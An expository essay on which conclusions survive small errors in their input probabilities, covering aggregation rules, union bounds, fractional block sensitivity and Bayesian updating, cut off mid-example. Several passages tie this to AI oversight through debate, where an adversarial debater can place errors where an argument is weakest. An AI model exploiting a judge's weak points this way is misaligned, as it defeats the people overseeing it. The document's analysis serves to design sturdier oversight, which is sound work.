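# Which conclusions survive small errors in the probabilities behind them

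## What it means for a conclusion to survive small errors

Most conclusions rest on other statements, which people are seldom certain of. An engineer puts the probability that a part will arrive on time at about 0.95, and a doctor puts the probability that a test result is genuine at about 0.90. They then use such numbers, formally or informally, to estimate the probability of a conclusion. The numbers are always slightly wrong. A conclusion is robust if small changes to them barely change its probability, and fragile if small changes can overturn it.

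Small errors in the same probabilities can change one conclusion much more than another. Suppose a rocket can launch on Friday only if ten independent conditions all hold (weather, fuel, tracking station and so on), each with probability 0.95. The probability of a Friday launch is then 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If the true probability of each condition is 0.90, the launch probability falls to about 0.35. Now suppose a drug counts as effective if at least six of ten independent findings hold up, each with probability 0.95. That conclusion has a probability of about 0.9999, which falls only to about 0.998 if the probability of each finding is 0.90.

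People who act on estimates need to know which of these situations they are in, because the launch figure needs better inputs before anyone relies on it and the drug figure mostly does not. Designers of AI oversight need to know too, because the case for an AI system's safety also combines many uncertain findings. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that such a case can be catastrophically flawed even if no single piece of evidence in it is wrong.

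### The basic vocabulary

Each of the ten launch conditions is a subclaim, a statement on which a larger conclusion rests. Its 0.95 is an intermediate probability, and the drop to 0.90 is a perturbation, a change made to test its effect on the conclusion. The aggregation rule determines whether the conclusion is true, given which subclaims are true. The rule is "all ten must hold" for the launch and "at least six must hold" for the drug. The two arguments differ only in this rule, so it fully explains why the perturbation affects their conclusions differently.

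Probabilities near 0 and 1 are easier to compare as odds, the ratio p/(1−p). A probability of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 and a probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, so a drop of five percentage points more than halves the odds. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is more convenient because independent pieces of evidence add on that scale. Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a codebreaking paper from the Second World War typeset decades later, measured evidence in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm. Odds of 19 to 1 are 12.8 decibans, and odds of 9 to 1 are 9.5 decibans.

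Each piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Turing's example is a man who may have died of heart failure, with statistics that Turing admitted were probably hopeless. Two thirds of men who die of heart failure die in bed, against a quarter of men who die of other causes, so learning that the man died in bed has a likelihood ratio of 8/3, or 4.3 decibans. A father who died of heart failure adds 3.8 decibans, and a ground-floor bedroom adds 10. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the starting odds are 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. The total is 12.1 decibans, which is odds of about 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Adding these numbers is valid only if the three facts are independent among men who died of heart failure, and also among men who did not.

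Whether a conclusion "barely moves" depends on the scale used. In the drug example the odds fell from about 15,700 to 1 to about 610 to 1, a factor of 26, while the launch odds fell only by a factor of 2.8. The drug conclusion therefore moved much further when measured in odds. Its chance of being wrong rose from 6 in 100,000 to 160 in 100,000, which is still negligible for most purposes but too high for a regulator who tolerates one mistaken approval in 10,000.

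The regulator's limit is a decision threshold, the probability at which the verdict changes. The margin is the distance from the estimate to the threshold. Someone who will travel to see the launch only if it is more likely than not has a threshold of 0.50. If their estimate is 0.60, their margin is 0.10. Thresholds depend on what is at stake, and one problem can have several. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two for a physician who suspects a disease. The physician should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without further tests above the upper one.

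### Probability, verdict and ranking

Calling a conclusion robust can mean that an error doesn't change its probability, the verdict (the yes-or-no answer or the action chosen), or the ranking of several options. An error can change one of these without changing another.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 provided an example in early 2025, when it had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers and modellers, issues a warning when an object larger than about ten metres has an impact probability above 1%. According to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), the probability was 1.2% on 27 January and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. One more night of observations cut it to 1.5%, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The probability had halved, but the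 asteroid still met the threshold for a warning, though the margin had shrunk from 2.1 percentage points to 0.5. The following night's data lowered the probability to 0.28%, and the asteroid no longer met the threshold. New evidence caused these changes, whereas a perturbation imitates a mistake, but in both cases the conclusion changes only if the probability crosses the threshold.

A conclusion can also be right even when the probability behind it is badly wrong. The naive Bayesian classifier sorts cases into classes by multiplying together the probabilities of their features, as if the features were independent within each class, which they usually are not. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, found it more accurate than C4.5, a leading decision-tree program of the time, on 19 of 28 data sets and less accurate on 9.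 Their explanation is that the classifier sorts a case correctly as long as it gives the correct class the highest probability, by any margin.

Suppose the program counts one piece of evidence twice, with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the starting odds are even, it arrives at 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90, when the correct answer is 3 to 1, or 0.75. It still picks the right class, even though the probability is wrong. If the starting odds are 1 to 5, the double count gives 9 to 5 when the correct odds are 3 to 5, so the program picks the wrong class.

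A small error in a probability can reverse a decision without changing which explanation is most likely. Chan and Darwiche (2014), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, studied a belief network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities for each, that describes a fire alarm. Given a report that people are leaving the building and no sign of smoke, the network puts the probability that someone tampered with the alarm at 0.50 and the probability of a fire at 0.03. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036, or halving the chance of a false report from 0.01 to 0.005, is enough to raise the 0.50 to 0.65. A building manager who calls the police when the probability of tampering reaches 0.60 would therefore reverse the decision because of a 0.016 difference in the prior, which hardly anyone could estimate that precisely. Tampering remains far more likely than fire throughout,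 so a manager who only wanted to know what to check first could ignore the difference.

Errors that affect every option equally do especially little harm to a ranking. A forecaster who is ten points too optimistic about each of five projects still puts them in the right order. But two options at 0.51 and 0.49 can change places if one estimate is off by 0.03, though the verdict on each may stay the same.

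### Random, systematic and chosen errors

Errors of the same size do very different amounts of damage depending on how they arise. JCGM, the international committee that publishes the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component of error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. Its average over endless repetitions is generally taken to be zero. Systematic error is the rest, which repetition does not average away.

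In the launch example, if five of the ten estimates are too high by 0.05 and five are too low by 0.05, the correct launch probability is 0.59, close to the original 0.60. If seven are too high and three too low, it is 0.48. If all ten are too high, as a systematic bias towards optimism would make them, it is 0.35. Lowering the probability of each condition from 0.95 to 0.933 is enough to reduce the launch probability to 0.5, whereas the probabilities of the ten drug findings would each have to fall to about 0.55 to reduce the drug's probability to the same level.

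An opponent can do worse than either. Suppose that all ten subclaims are true, and that a judge learns about each one from a report that is wrong one time in ten. This fixes each report's error rate and leaves open only which errors occur together.

| Aggregation rule | Conclusion wrong if errors strike independently | Conclusion wrong if an opponent places them |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must hold | 65% of the time | 100% of the time |
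| At least six must hold | 0.16% of the time | 20% of the time |

In the launch case, the opponent falsifies exactly one report on every occasion, chosen at random. Each report is still wrong only one time in ten, but the conclusion is always wrong. In the drug case, the opponent does nothing four times out of five, and on the fifth occasion falsifies five reports at random, which leaves only five findings intact when the rule requires six. Each report is again wrong one time in ten (a fifth of the occasions, times a half), and the conclusion fails on one occasion in five, about 120 times as often as under independent errors. No opponent can do better, because the error rates allow an average of one false report per occasion and overturning the conclusion takes at least five. The conclusion's error rate is therefore 10 times that of a single report in the launch case and 2 times in the drug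 case. Mathematicians call these factors the fractional block sensitivity of the two rules.

A conclusion can survive random errors but fail when an opponent chooses them. Independent errors mostly fall where they do no harm, and several harmful ones rarely occur together. An opponent can put every error where it does harm.

Logicians reached the same worst case without an opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) describes a theorem that Patrick Suppes proved and Ernest Adams developed. Under this theorem, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. Ten premises with an uncertainty of 0.10 each add up to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the launch. A refined version gives less weight to premises that the argument can partly do without. The drug conclusion fails only if five findings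 fail, so each finding gets a weight of one fifth, and the bound is 0.20, the same as the opponent's best result.

The gap is just as wide for error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it despite noise. If noise flips each bit independently with probability 1/4, a good code can deliver about 0.19 bits of message for each bit sent. *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (Guruswami and Smith, 2010) explains that the achievable rate drops to zero if an adversary can choose which quarter of the bits to flip. The adversary chooses flips that make the encoded message hard to distinguish from the encoding of a different message.

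An adversary's knowledge seems to matter more than its intent. Guruswami and Smith also built codes for an adversary who knows the code and the message and may choose any pattern of flips, but who can't see the random choices the sender makes while encoding. Against that adversary, the codes regain the full rate available under random noise. Errors do the most damage when whoever places them can see where the argument is weak. This is the situation in debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges a small part of the argument. Irving, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), therefore proposes letting the objecting debater overwrite the human's answers on a small fraction of questions of its choice, so that the other side can win only with an argument that survives those changes.

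## How the form of an argument sets its sensitivity

Many arguments combine their subclaims by one of four rules. In the launch example, all subclaims must hold, and in the drug example, most of them must. Under the third rule, one is enough, as when a patient with ten possible kidney donors needs only one match. The fourth rule, parity, is rarer. Suppose ten people pass a yes-or-no message down a line, and each may reverse it by mistake. The message arrives correctly if the number of reversals is even, because each pair of reversals cancels out.

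### Independent errors

If errors are independent, a derivative measures the effect of a small change in one subclaim's probability. This derivative is the change in the conclusion's probability per unit of change in the subclaim's probability. It equals the conclusion's probability when the subclaim is certainly true minus the conclusion's probability when the subclaim is certainly false. Engineers call the same quantity Birnbaum importance and use it to find the parts of a machine that matter most. According to *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019), it equals the probability that a part is critical, meaning that the other parts are in a state where this one decides whether the machine works.

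A launch condition is critical only if the other nine hold, and the probability of that is 0.95^9, or about 0.63. Lowering one condition's probability from 0.95 to 0.90 therefore lowers the launch probability by 0.63 × 0.05, or about 0.03. A drug finding is critical only if exactly five of the other nine hold up, which almost never happens when each has a probability of 0.95. The table gives the derivative for ten subclaims that all have the same probability p.

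| Aggregation rule | Derivative for one subclaim | p = 0.95 | p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must hold | p^9 | 0.63 | 0.002 |
| One suffices | (1−p)^9 | 0.000000000002 | 0.002 |
| At least six must hold | Probability that exactly five of the other nine hold | 0.0006 | 0.25 |
| An even number must fail (parity) | (2p−1)^9 | 0.39 | 0 |

When every probability shifts by the same small amount, their effects on the conclusion's probability add up, a result known as the Russo–Margulis lemma. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) gives a proof that starts by assigning each input its own probability. At p = 0.95, the ten derivatives sum to 6.3 for the launch and 0.006 for the drug. If all ten probabilities fall by one percentage point, the launch probability falls by about six points, while the drug's probability hardly changes.

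At p = 0.50 the order reverses. The launch is almost certain to fail, so small changes barely affect its probability of success, but the drug's total derivative is 2.5. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) includes the general result that, at p = 0.50, majority vote has the largest total derivative of any rule in which an extra true subclaim never hurts the conclusion. Majority vote's total derivative at this point grows with the square root of the number of subclaims. For 99 findings it is about 8, so raising each finding from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the probability of a majority from 0.50 to about 0.58. A majority vote is robust only if the probabilities are well away from one half. At other probabilities, other rules can be much more sensitive than majority vote is at 0.50. For example, if 99 conditions must all hold and each has a probability of 0.99, the total derivative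 is 37.

When the probabilities differ, the rule also determines which subclaim deserves the most attention. If all the subclaims must hold, it is the least probable one. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) illustrates this with a machine whose three parts must all work. With conditions at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, the derivative is 0.94 for the least probable condition and 0.67 for the most probable. If one subclaim is enough, the most probable one deserves the most attention. With three possible donors at 0.70, 0.30 and 0.10, the derivative is 0.63 for the most probable donor and 0.21 for the least probable.

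Under parity, unlike the other rules, everyone in the line is always critical, because one more reversal always changes the message. If each person passes the message on correctly with probability 0.95, the derivative is still only 0.39, because a reversal can repair a wrong message as well as spoil a correct one. The message arrives correctly with probability 0.67 in that case, and with probability 0.55, little better than a coin toss, if each person's probability falls to 0.90.

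### The union bound

These figures depend on independence, which people often assume without evidence. Even without independence, the probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the errors' individual probabilities, a rule called the union bound. If a launch requires ten conditions and each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of no launch is at most 50%, however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the chance is about 40%.

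The theorem of Suppes and Adams on valid arguments applies this bound, because a valid argument's conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bound cannot be improved if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them. The conclusion's uncertainty then reaches the full sum of the premises' uncertainties when no two premises are false together, as with the launch opponent, who falsified one report at a time.

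This limits how many premises an argument can use. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, pointed out that if each premise has an uncertainty of ε and the argument needs all of them, 1/ε premises are enough to allow a conclusion with a probability of zero. At 5% uncertainty each, that is twenty premises. An argument with more premises than that can give a guarantee only if it has enough redundancy for the conclusion to follow without some of them.

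An example in the encyclopedia, retold here about a ferry, illustrates the value of redundancy. The ferry will sail if its captain is aboard and at least one of its two engines works. The premise that the captain is aboard has an uncertainty of 1/11, and the premise that a given engine works has an uncertainty of 2/11. The argument also includes an irrelevant premise, that the café is open, with an uncertainty of 4/11. The plain union bound adds the uncertainties of all four premises, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 9/11. Leaving out the café reduces the bound to 5/11. The refined version of the theorem gives each engine premise a weight of one half, because either engine can replace the other, and this reduces the bound to 3/11, or about 0.27. If the failures were independent, the conclusion's actual uncertainty would be about 0.12.

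### Fractional block sensitivity

Solving an optimisation problem gives the exact worst case for any aggregation rule. Adams and Levine formulated this problem for logical arguments in 1975. Complexity theorists, who study how much work a computation needs, later arrived at the same quantity, fractional block sensitivity (ρ). It was 10 for the launch and 2 for the drug. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit two groups with introducing it independently.

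A sensitive block is a set of subclaims whose true answers, if all reversed at once, would reverse the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion requires at least two of three studies to be sound, and all three are. Reversing the answer for one study doesn't change the conclusion, but reversing the answers for any two does. The sensitive blocks are therefore the three pairs and the full set of three.

A simple measure of fragility would be the number of sensitive blocks that fit side by side without overlapping. Here that number is 1, because any two pairs share a study. Fractional block sensitivity allows overlapping blocks to share. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that for every subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. Then ρ is the largest total weight possible:

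ρ = maximum of Σ w_B, where for each subclaim i, the sum of w_B over the blocks containing i is at most 1.

In the example, each pair can have a weight of 1/2. Each study belongs to two pairs, so the weights of its pairs add up to 1, and ρ is 1.5.

The weights amount to a plan for an opponent who wants the conclusion to be wrong. If the opponent can make each study wrong 10% of the time, the best plan is to pick each of the three pairs of studies 5% of the time and make both studies in it wrong. The conclusion is then wrong 15% of the time, 1.5 times as often as each study. Adams and Levine compared this worst case with independent errors, under which the conclusion is wrong 2.8% of the time.

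Every problem of this type, called a linear program, has a mirror image, or dual, with the same solution. The dual puts weights on the subclaims instead of the blocks. Give each subclaim i a weight t_i of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest total weight possible:

ρ = minimum of Σ t_i, where for each sensitive block B, the sum of t_i over the subclaims in B is at least 1.

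With three studies, a weight of 1/2 on each is enough, so the total is again 1.5. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two problems as packing weight into the blocks and spreading weight over the subclaims to hit every block.

A checker who can inspect only one subclaim can use the dual weights to choose it, picking each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If errors have overturned the conclusion, the wrong subclaims have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so the checker finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, the checker picks one of three studies at random. If two are wrong, the chance of picking a wrong one is 2/3, which equals 1/ρ with ρ = 1.5.

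We can use the same weights to prove that no opponent can beat the plan above. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined weight of the wrong subclaims is at most ρε on average. Whenever the conclusion is wrong, that combined weight is at least 1, so the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) call an argument ρ-stable if, for every ε, errors that affect each subclaim with probability at most ε make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are correlated. They show that this holds exactly when the argument's fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. Their proof treats the probability of each possible set of errors as a weight. Dividing these weights by ε turns the limit on each subclaim's error rate into the limit of 1 in the linear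 program for fractional block sensitivity.

Real subclaims seldom have equal uncertainties, and Adams and Levine also cover the unequal case. If the three studies have uncertainties of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30, the first two are enough to establish the conclusion, so its uncertainty is at most 0.03. Reducing the 0.30 to 0.10 would not lower that bound. Adams and Levine suggest that people who care mainly about the conclusion should work hardest to confirm the premises with the largest weights. They caution that confirming one premise can change the probabilities of the others, which fixed weights do not account for.

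### Values for the common rules

If all q subclaims must hold and all are true, reversing any one of them reverses the conclusion. Each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so ρ = q. If exactly one subclaim is false, the conclusion is false and can be reversed only by reversing that subclaim and no others. That subclaim is the only sensitive block, so ρ = 1. With ten launch conditions, "the launch will go ahead" has a ρ of 10, but "the launch will not go ahead, because the fuel is contaminated" is no more uncertain than the claim that the fuel is contaminated.

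If one true subclaim is enough for the conclusion, ρ is q when all the subclaims are false and 1 when any is true. It stays at 1 even if five donors match, because an opponent can make all five tests wrong on the same occasions. Redundancy alone can therefore never bring a conclusion's guaranteed error rate below that of its subclaims. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 0.10, all five tests would be wrong only once in 100,000 cases. For parity, reversing any one subclaim changes the conclusion whatever the other answers are, so ρ is always q.

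If m subclaims support the conclusion of a majority vote, and k of them must be false to overturn it, then ρ = m/k. For the lower bound, an opponent who falsifies k supporters at random always overturns the conclusion, but each supporter is wrong only a fraction k/m of the time. The conclusion's error rate is therefore m/k times that of a supporter, so ρ is at least m/k. For the upper bound, giving each supporter a weight of 1/k gives every sensitive block a weight of at least 1, because each block contains at least k supporters. The total weight is m/k, so ρ is at most m/k.

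With 99 findings, a majority is 50:

| Findings in favour | Number that must fall | ρ | Highest error rate of the conclusion if each finding is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 3.9% |
| 90 | 41 | 2.2 | 2.2% |
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 1.98% |

Most of the improvement comes early. Going from 50 supporting findings to 66 reduces ρ by a factor of 13, while going from 66 to full agreement only halves it. Checking becomes easier in the same proportion. If the conclusion is wrong and someone checks supporting findings at random, with replacement, they need three checks for a better-than-even chance of finding an error when there are 66 supporting findings, and 35 when there are 50.

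Brown-Cohen and colleagues and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) both use the example of a scientific literature in which two thirds of the papers support a claim, and both give ρ = 4, working with proportions. Support has to fall from two thirds to one half, a loss of one sixth of all papers, which is one quarter of the supporting papers. With 99 papers, one sixth would be 16.5. Since papers come in whole numbers, 17 of the 66 supporting papers must fall, and the exact value is 66/17, or about 3.9.

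Adams and Levine's example of a telephone survey shows how much the wording of a conclusion matters. Of 1,000 people, 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion "exactly 629 are Democrats" fails if any single report is wrong, so ρ = 1,000. The conclusion "at least 600 are Democrats" fails only if at least 30 of the 629 reports are wrong, so ρ is about 21. If each report has a 2% chance of being wrong, the exact count has no guarantee, and the looser conclusion has an error rate of at most 42%, which is still a weak guarantee. If the errors were independent, the looser conclusion would be wrong less than once in 10,000 surveys, so most people's confidence in it depends on assuming independence, which the reports do not establish.

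Two conclusions can also differ in sensitivity when they rest on the same number of comparisons. Ten objects allow 45 comparisons between pairs. Suppose all 45 indicate that the two objects compared are identical, and someone concludes that all ten are identical. If one object is different, all nine comparisons involving it are wrong. Adams and Levine show that the conclusion's error rate is therefore at most 45/9, or 5, times that of a single comparison. Now suppose the comparisons rank the objects by weight. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking makes only one comparison wrong, so the bound rises to 9 times, one for each pair of neighbours, and the other 36 comparisons don't lower it.

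A rule can be robust for some truth values and fragile for others. Kulkarni and Tal proved that if all n subclaims play the same role in a rule and the conclusion is not fixed in advance, ρ is at least the square root of n for at least one combination of truth values. With 100 subclaims, every such rule therefore has a ρ of at least 10 for some combination. Majority vote has a much higher ρ when the vote is close. One rule whose ρ never exceeds 10 divides the 100 subclaims into ten groups of ten and accepts the conclusion if every subclaim in at least one group holds. An example is a launch that can go ahead under any of ten separate plans, each with its own ten conditions.

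Some of the fragility comes from requiring a yes-or-no conclusion. *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026) extends the definition to conclusions that take any value between 0 and 1, by measuring how far a block of errors moves the conclusion instead of whether it reverses it. If 50 of 99 findings hold up, the verdict "most findings hold up" has a ρ of 50, while the proportion that hold up has a ρ of 1 under the extended definition, because one wrong finding changes it by 1/99.

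### Arguments with several levels

Subclaims usually rest on further subclaims. A paper supports a drug only if its data are sound, and its data are sound only if the measurements were. If the basic subclaims are wrong with probability at most ε, the subclaims one level up are wrong with probability at most ρε, those two levels up with probability at most ρ²ε, and those d levels up with probability at most ρ^d ε. Kulkarni and Tal give the general rule that the sensitivity of a nested argument is at most the product of its levels' sensitivities. Li and colleagues prove that the sensitivity is also at least ρ^d if every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two branches rest on the same basic subclaim.

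Suppose an argument rests on a majority vote over 99 subclaims, each of which depends on a majority vote over 99 more, for five levels. If ρ = 4 at every step, the factor is 4^5, or 1,024. (Using the exact value of ρ for 66 of 99 gives 882.) The argument has 99^5 basic subclaims, about 9.5 billion, so it would be some nine million times as sensitive if all of them had to hold. Even with majority votes, guaranteeing that the conclusion is wrong at most 10% of the time requires each basic subclaim to be wrong at most about once in 10,000 times.

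When errors are independent, the error rate can instead shrink from level to level. In a tree where at least two of three subclaims must hold at each level, basic subclaims that are wrong 10% of the time lead to error rates of 2.8%, 0.23% and 0.0016% on the next three levels. In the worst case, where errors are not independent, the same tree has error rates of 15%, 22.5% and 34%.

A low ρ at each step doesn't help if the argument needs enough steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a standard way to check a long calculation by repeatedly splitting it in half. The whole is correct if both halves are correct, each half is correct if both its quarters are, and so on. Each split has a ρ of only 2, which is lower than in the literature example, but twenty levels of splitting give a factor of 2^20, or 1,048,576, which is the number of basic steps. Grouping the steps in pairs doesn't reduce this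 factor, because every step must still be correct.

### Fragile arguments and fragile questions

The same question can have a fragile decomposition and a robust one. For example, trial division shows that 1,000,003 is prime using 168 subclaims, each stating that a different prime below 1,000 does not divide it. All of the subclaims must hold, and all of them do, so ρ = 168.

The Miller–Rabin test leads to a different decomposition. It runs a short calculation on the number, using a smaller number as a base. A prime passes with every base, and an odd composite number passes with at most a quarter of them, so an odd number is prime exactly when it passes with more than half of the bases. Each subclaim is that the number passes with a particular base, and the rule is "most must hold". For a prime, all the subclaims are true and ρ is about 2. For a composite number, at least three quarters are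 false and ρ is at most about 3. If each calculation has a 1% chance of error, trial division guarantees nothing about 1,000,003, while the majority result over the bases is wrong at most about 2% of the time.

Trial division is the more robust of the two for the neighbouring number 1,000,001. This number is 101 × 9,901, so exactly one of the 168 subclaims is false, and ρ = 1. A reader can check the answer with a single division by 101.

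Fragility is therefore primarily a property of arguments. A question is fragile only if every available argument about it is fragile, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate method requires a debater to find only one stable decomposition. They acknowledge that for some problems, every decomposition a debater can find efficiently may be unstable, even when the debater knows the right answer. Which arguments are available depends on what a person knows. For example, the primality of 1,000,003 is a fragile conclusion for someone who knows only trial division.

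## How errors pass through Bayesian updating

The rules in the previous section combine subclaims that are each either true or false. Evidence often works differently, because a single piece makes a conclusion more or less probable without settling it. Bayes' rule combines such evidence, as in Turing's heart-failure example, by adding the logarithm of each piece's likelihood ratio (LR) to the log-odds of the hypothesis:

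final log-odds = initial log-odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

That example required independent pieces of evidence, but the formula also holds for dependent ones if each likelihood ratio takes account of the pieces already counted. Good (2003) points out in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* that a piece used a second time then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing.

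### How errors accumulate

If someone overestimates a likelihood ratio by a factor of 1.5, the final odds are too high by a factor of 1.5, whatever the starting odds and the other evidence. If several likelihood ratios are wrong, their error factors multiply, so the errors add on the log-odds scale.

Suppose an engineer suspects that a faulty seal made a pump fail. The engineer has five pieces of evidence and overestimates each likelihood ratio by a factor of 1.5, for example by using 3 where the correct value is 2. The five errors multiply the odds by 1.5^5, or about 7.6. If the engineer arrives at a probability of 99%, which is odds of 99 to 1, the correct odds are about 13 to 1, or 93%. If the engineer arrives at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, the correct odds are about 1 to 5, or 16%. The conclusion that the seal probably caused the failure survives the errors in the first case but not in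 the second.

Errors of this size are hard to notice. The statistician I. J. Good estimates in his survey *Weight of Evidence* that one deciban, a factor of about 5/4, is roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive. A factor of 1.5 is 1.8 decibans, so each of the engineer's estimates is off by less than twice that amount, but the total error is 8.8 decibans.

Independent errors partly cancel out. Good's 2003 paper proposes using a bell curve to describe the uncertainty about each log likelihood ratio. People can set the curve's width by naming a range they think has an even chance of containing the correct value. If the errors are independent, the width for the combined total of n equally uncertain pieces of evidence grows with √n instead of n. Suppose each of the engineer's five estimates has an even chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of the correct value.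 The final odds then have an even chance of being within a factor of 1.5^√5, or about 2.5, of the correct odds. For a stated probability of 60%, that is a range from 38% to 79%.

| Pieces of evidence | Error in the odds if every ratio is 1.5 times too high | Error in the odds that independent errors have an even chance of staying within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 3,300 | 6.1 |
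| 100 | 4 × 10^17 | 58 |

The total weight of n equally strong pieces of evidence is proportional to n. It grows faster than independent errors do, so a conclusion with such errors becomes more robust as evidence comes in. Systematic errors, however, grow as fast as the evidence. Twenty pieces with a correct likelihood ratio of 2 turn even odds into about a million to one, so the verdict is right even if the stated odds are 3,300 times too high. But suppose the evidence is uninformative, with a correct likelihood ratio of 1, and someone assigns each piece a ratio of 1.5. That person becomes more confident with each piece, going from even odds to 7.6 to 1 after five pieces and 3,300 to 1 after twenty.

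An error in the starting odds enters the calculation only once. Turing imagined three enciphered messages that each have V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th, and asked whether the cipher has a rule that puts them there. He put the initial probability at about 1 in 5,000,000, which included a 1 in 500 chance, "a complete guess", that any two neighbouring letters after the tenth would be fixed. A random pair of letters is VG 1 time in 676, so each message has a likelihood ratio of 676, and the three together raise the odds to about 60 to 1.

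If the complete guess was ten times too high, the correct odds are only 6 to 1. A fourth message with the same two letters would raise them to about 4,000 to 1, and the bad guess would hardly matter. If instead VG turns up by chance twice as often as Turing assumed, the odds are 8 times too high after three messages and 16 times too high after four.

Even exact likelihood ratios can lead to a wrong conclusion, because the evidence depends partly on luck. Good credits Turing with showing that if the total weight of evidence follows a bell curve, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its expected value. Evidence that should favour the truth by 9 decibans on average therefore has a standard deviation of about 9, and it points the wrong way about 15% of the time. The engineer's five small errors add up to 8.8 decibans, so they do about as much harm as one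 standard deviation of bad luck.

### Why conclusions near one half move most

The same error in log-odds has different effects on different probabilities. If L is the natural logarithm of the odds, the slope of the probability p with respect to L is

dp/dL = p(1 − p)

This slope is largest at p = 0.50, where it is 0.25, and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

| Stated probability | Slope p(1−p) | Correct probability if one ratio is 1.5 times too high | Correct probability if five are |
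|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.985 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The slope predicts small changes well. A factor of 1.5 is 0.405 on the natural log scale, and the slope at a stated probability of 0.60 is 0.24, so the predicted fall is 0.24 × 0.405, or 0.097. The actual fall is 0.10. The prediction can be far off for larger errors. Five errors of this size should lower 0.99 by 0.02, but they lower it by 0.06, because the slope gets steeper as the probability drops towards one half. Chan and Darwiche use the flatness near 0 and 1 to explain why confident diagnoses were robust in noise experiments on medical networks.

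Whether errors change a decision depends on the margin as well as the slope. The margin is easiest to compare with these errors when it is expressed as a ratio of odds. Suppose the engineer will replace every seal of this type if the probability is at least 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. A stated probability of 0.99 exceeds that threshold by a factor of 99/19, or 5.2. Four errors that each overstate the odds by a factor of 1.5 overstate them by 5.1 in total, which leaves the decision unchanged, but a fifth reverses it. If the threshold is 0.50 and the stated probability is 0.60, a single error of this size uses up the whole margin.

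### Inputs near 0 or 1

A small error in a probability near 0 or 1 can change a conclusion a lot, though conclusions that are themselves near 0 or 1 barely move. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* compares two drops of about one percentage point. A drop from 11% to 10% changes the log-odds by 0.15 bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds. A drop from 1% to one in a million changes them by 13.3 bits, a factor of about 10,000.

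Probabilities near zero are common in practice, and a small error in one can greatly change the result of an update. Suppose a sensor detects 90% of leaks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without a leak. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 900. If the false-alarm rate is actually 0.2%, the ratio is only 450, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point has doubled the calculated odds of a leak. An engineer might need several thousand days of records to tell the two rates apart. If the false-alarm rate were 30%, an error of the same size would change the likelihood ratio only from 3.00 to 2.99.

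### Bayesian networks and the sensitivity function

Evidence often bears on a hypothesis indirectly, through other uncertain claims. Belief networks (also called Bayesian networks), such as the fire-alarm model, represent these connections with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values, and each entry is a parameter. The probability of a complete state of the network is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

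Chan and Darwiche give a three-variable example that works like a staircase lamp with two switches. The lamp is on if both switches are up or both are down. The downstairs switch is up with probability 0.99, and the upstairs switch is up with probability x, independently. Someone sees that the lamp is on and wants to know whether the downstairs switch is up. The calculation takes three steps:

Pr(lamp on and downstairs switch up) = 0.99x

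Pr(lamp on) = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.98x + 0.01

Pr(downstairs switch up, given lamp on) = 0.99x / (0.98x + 0.01)

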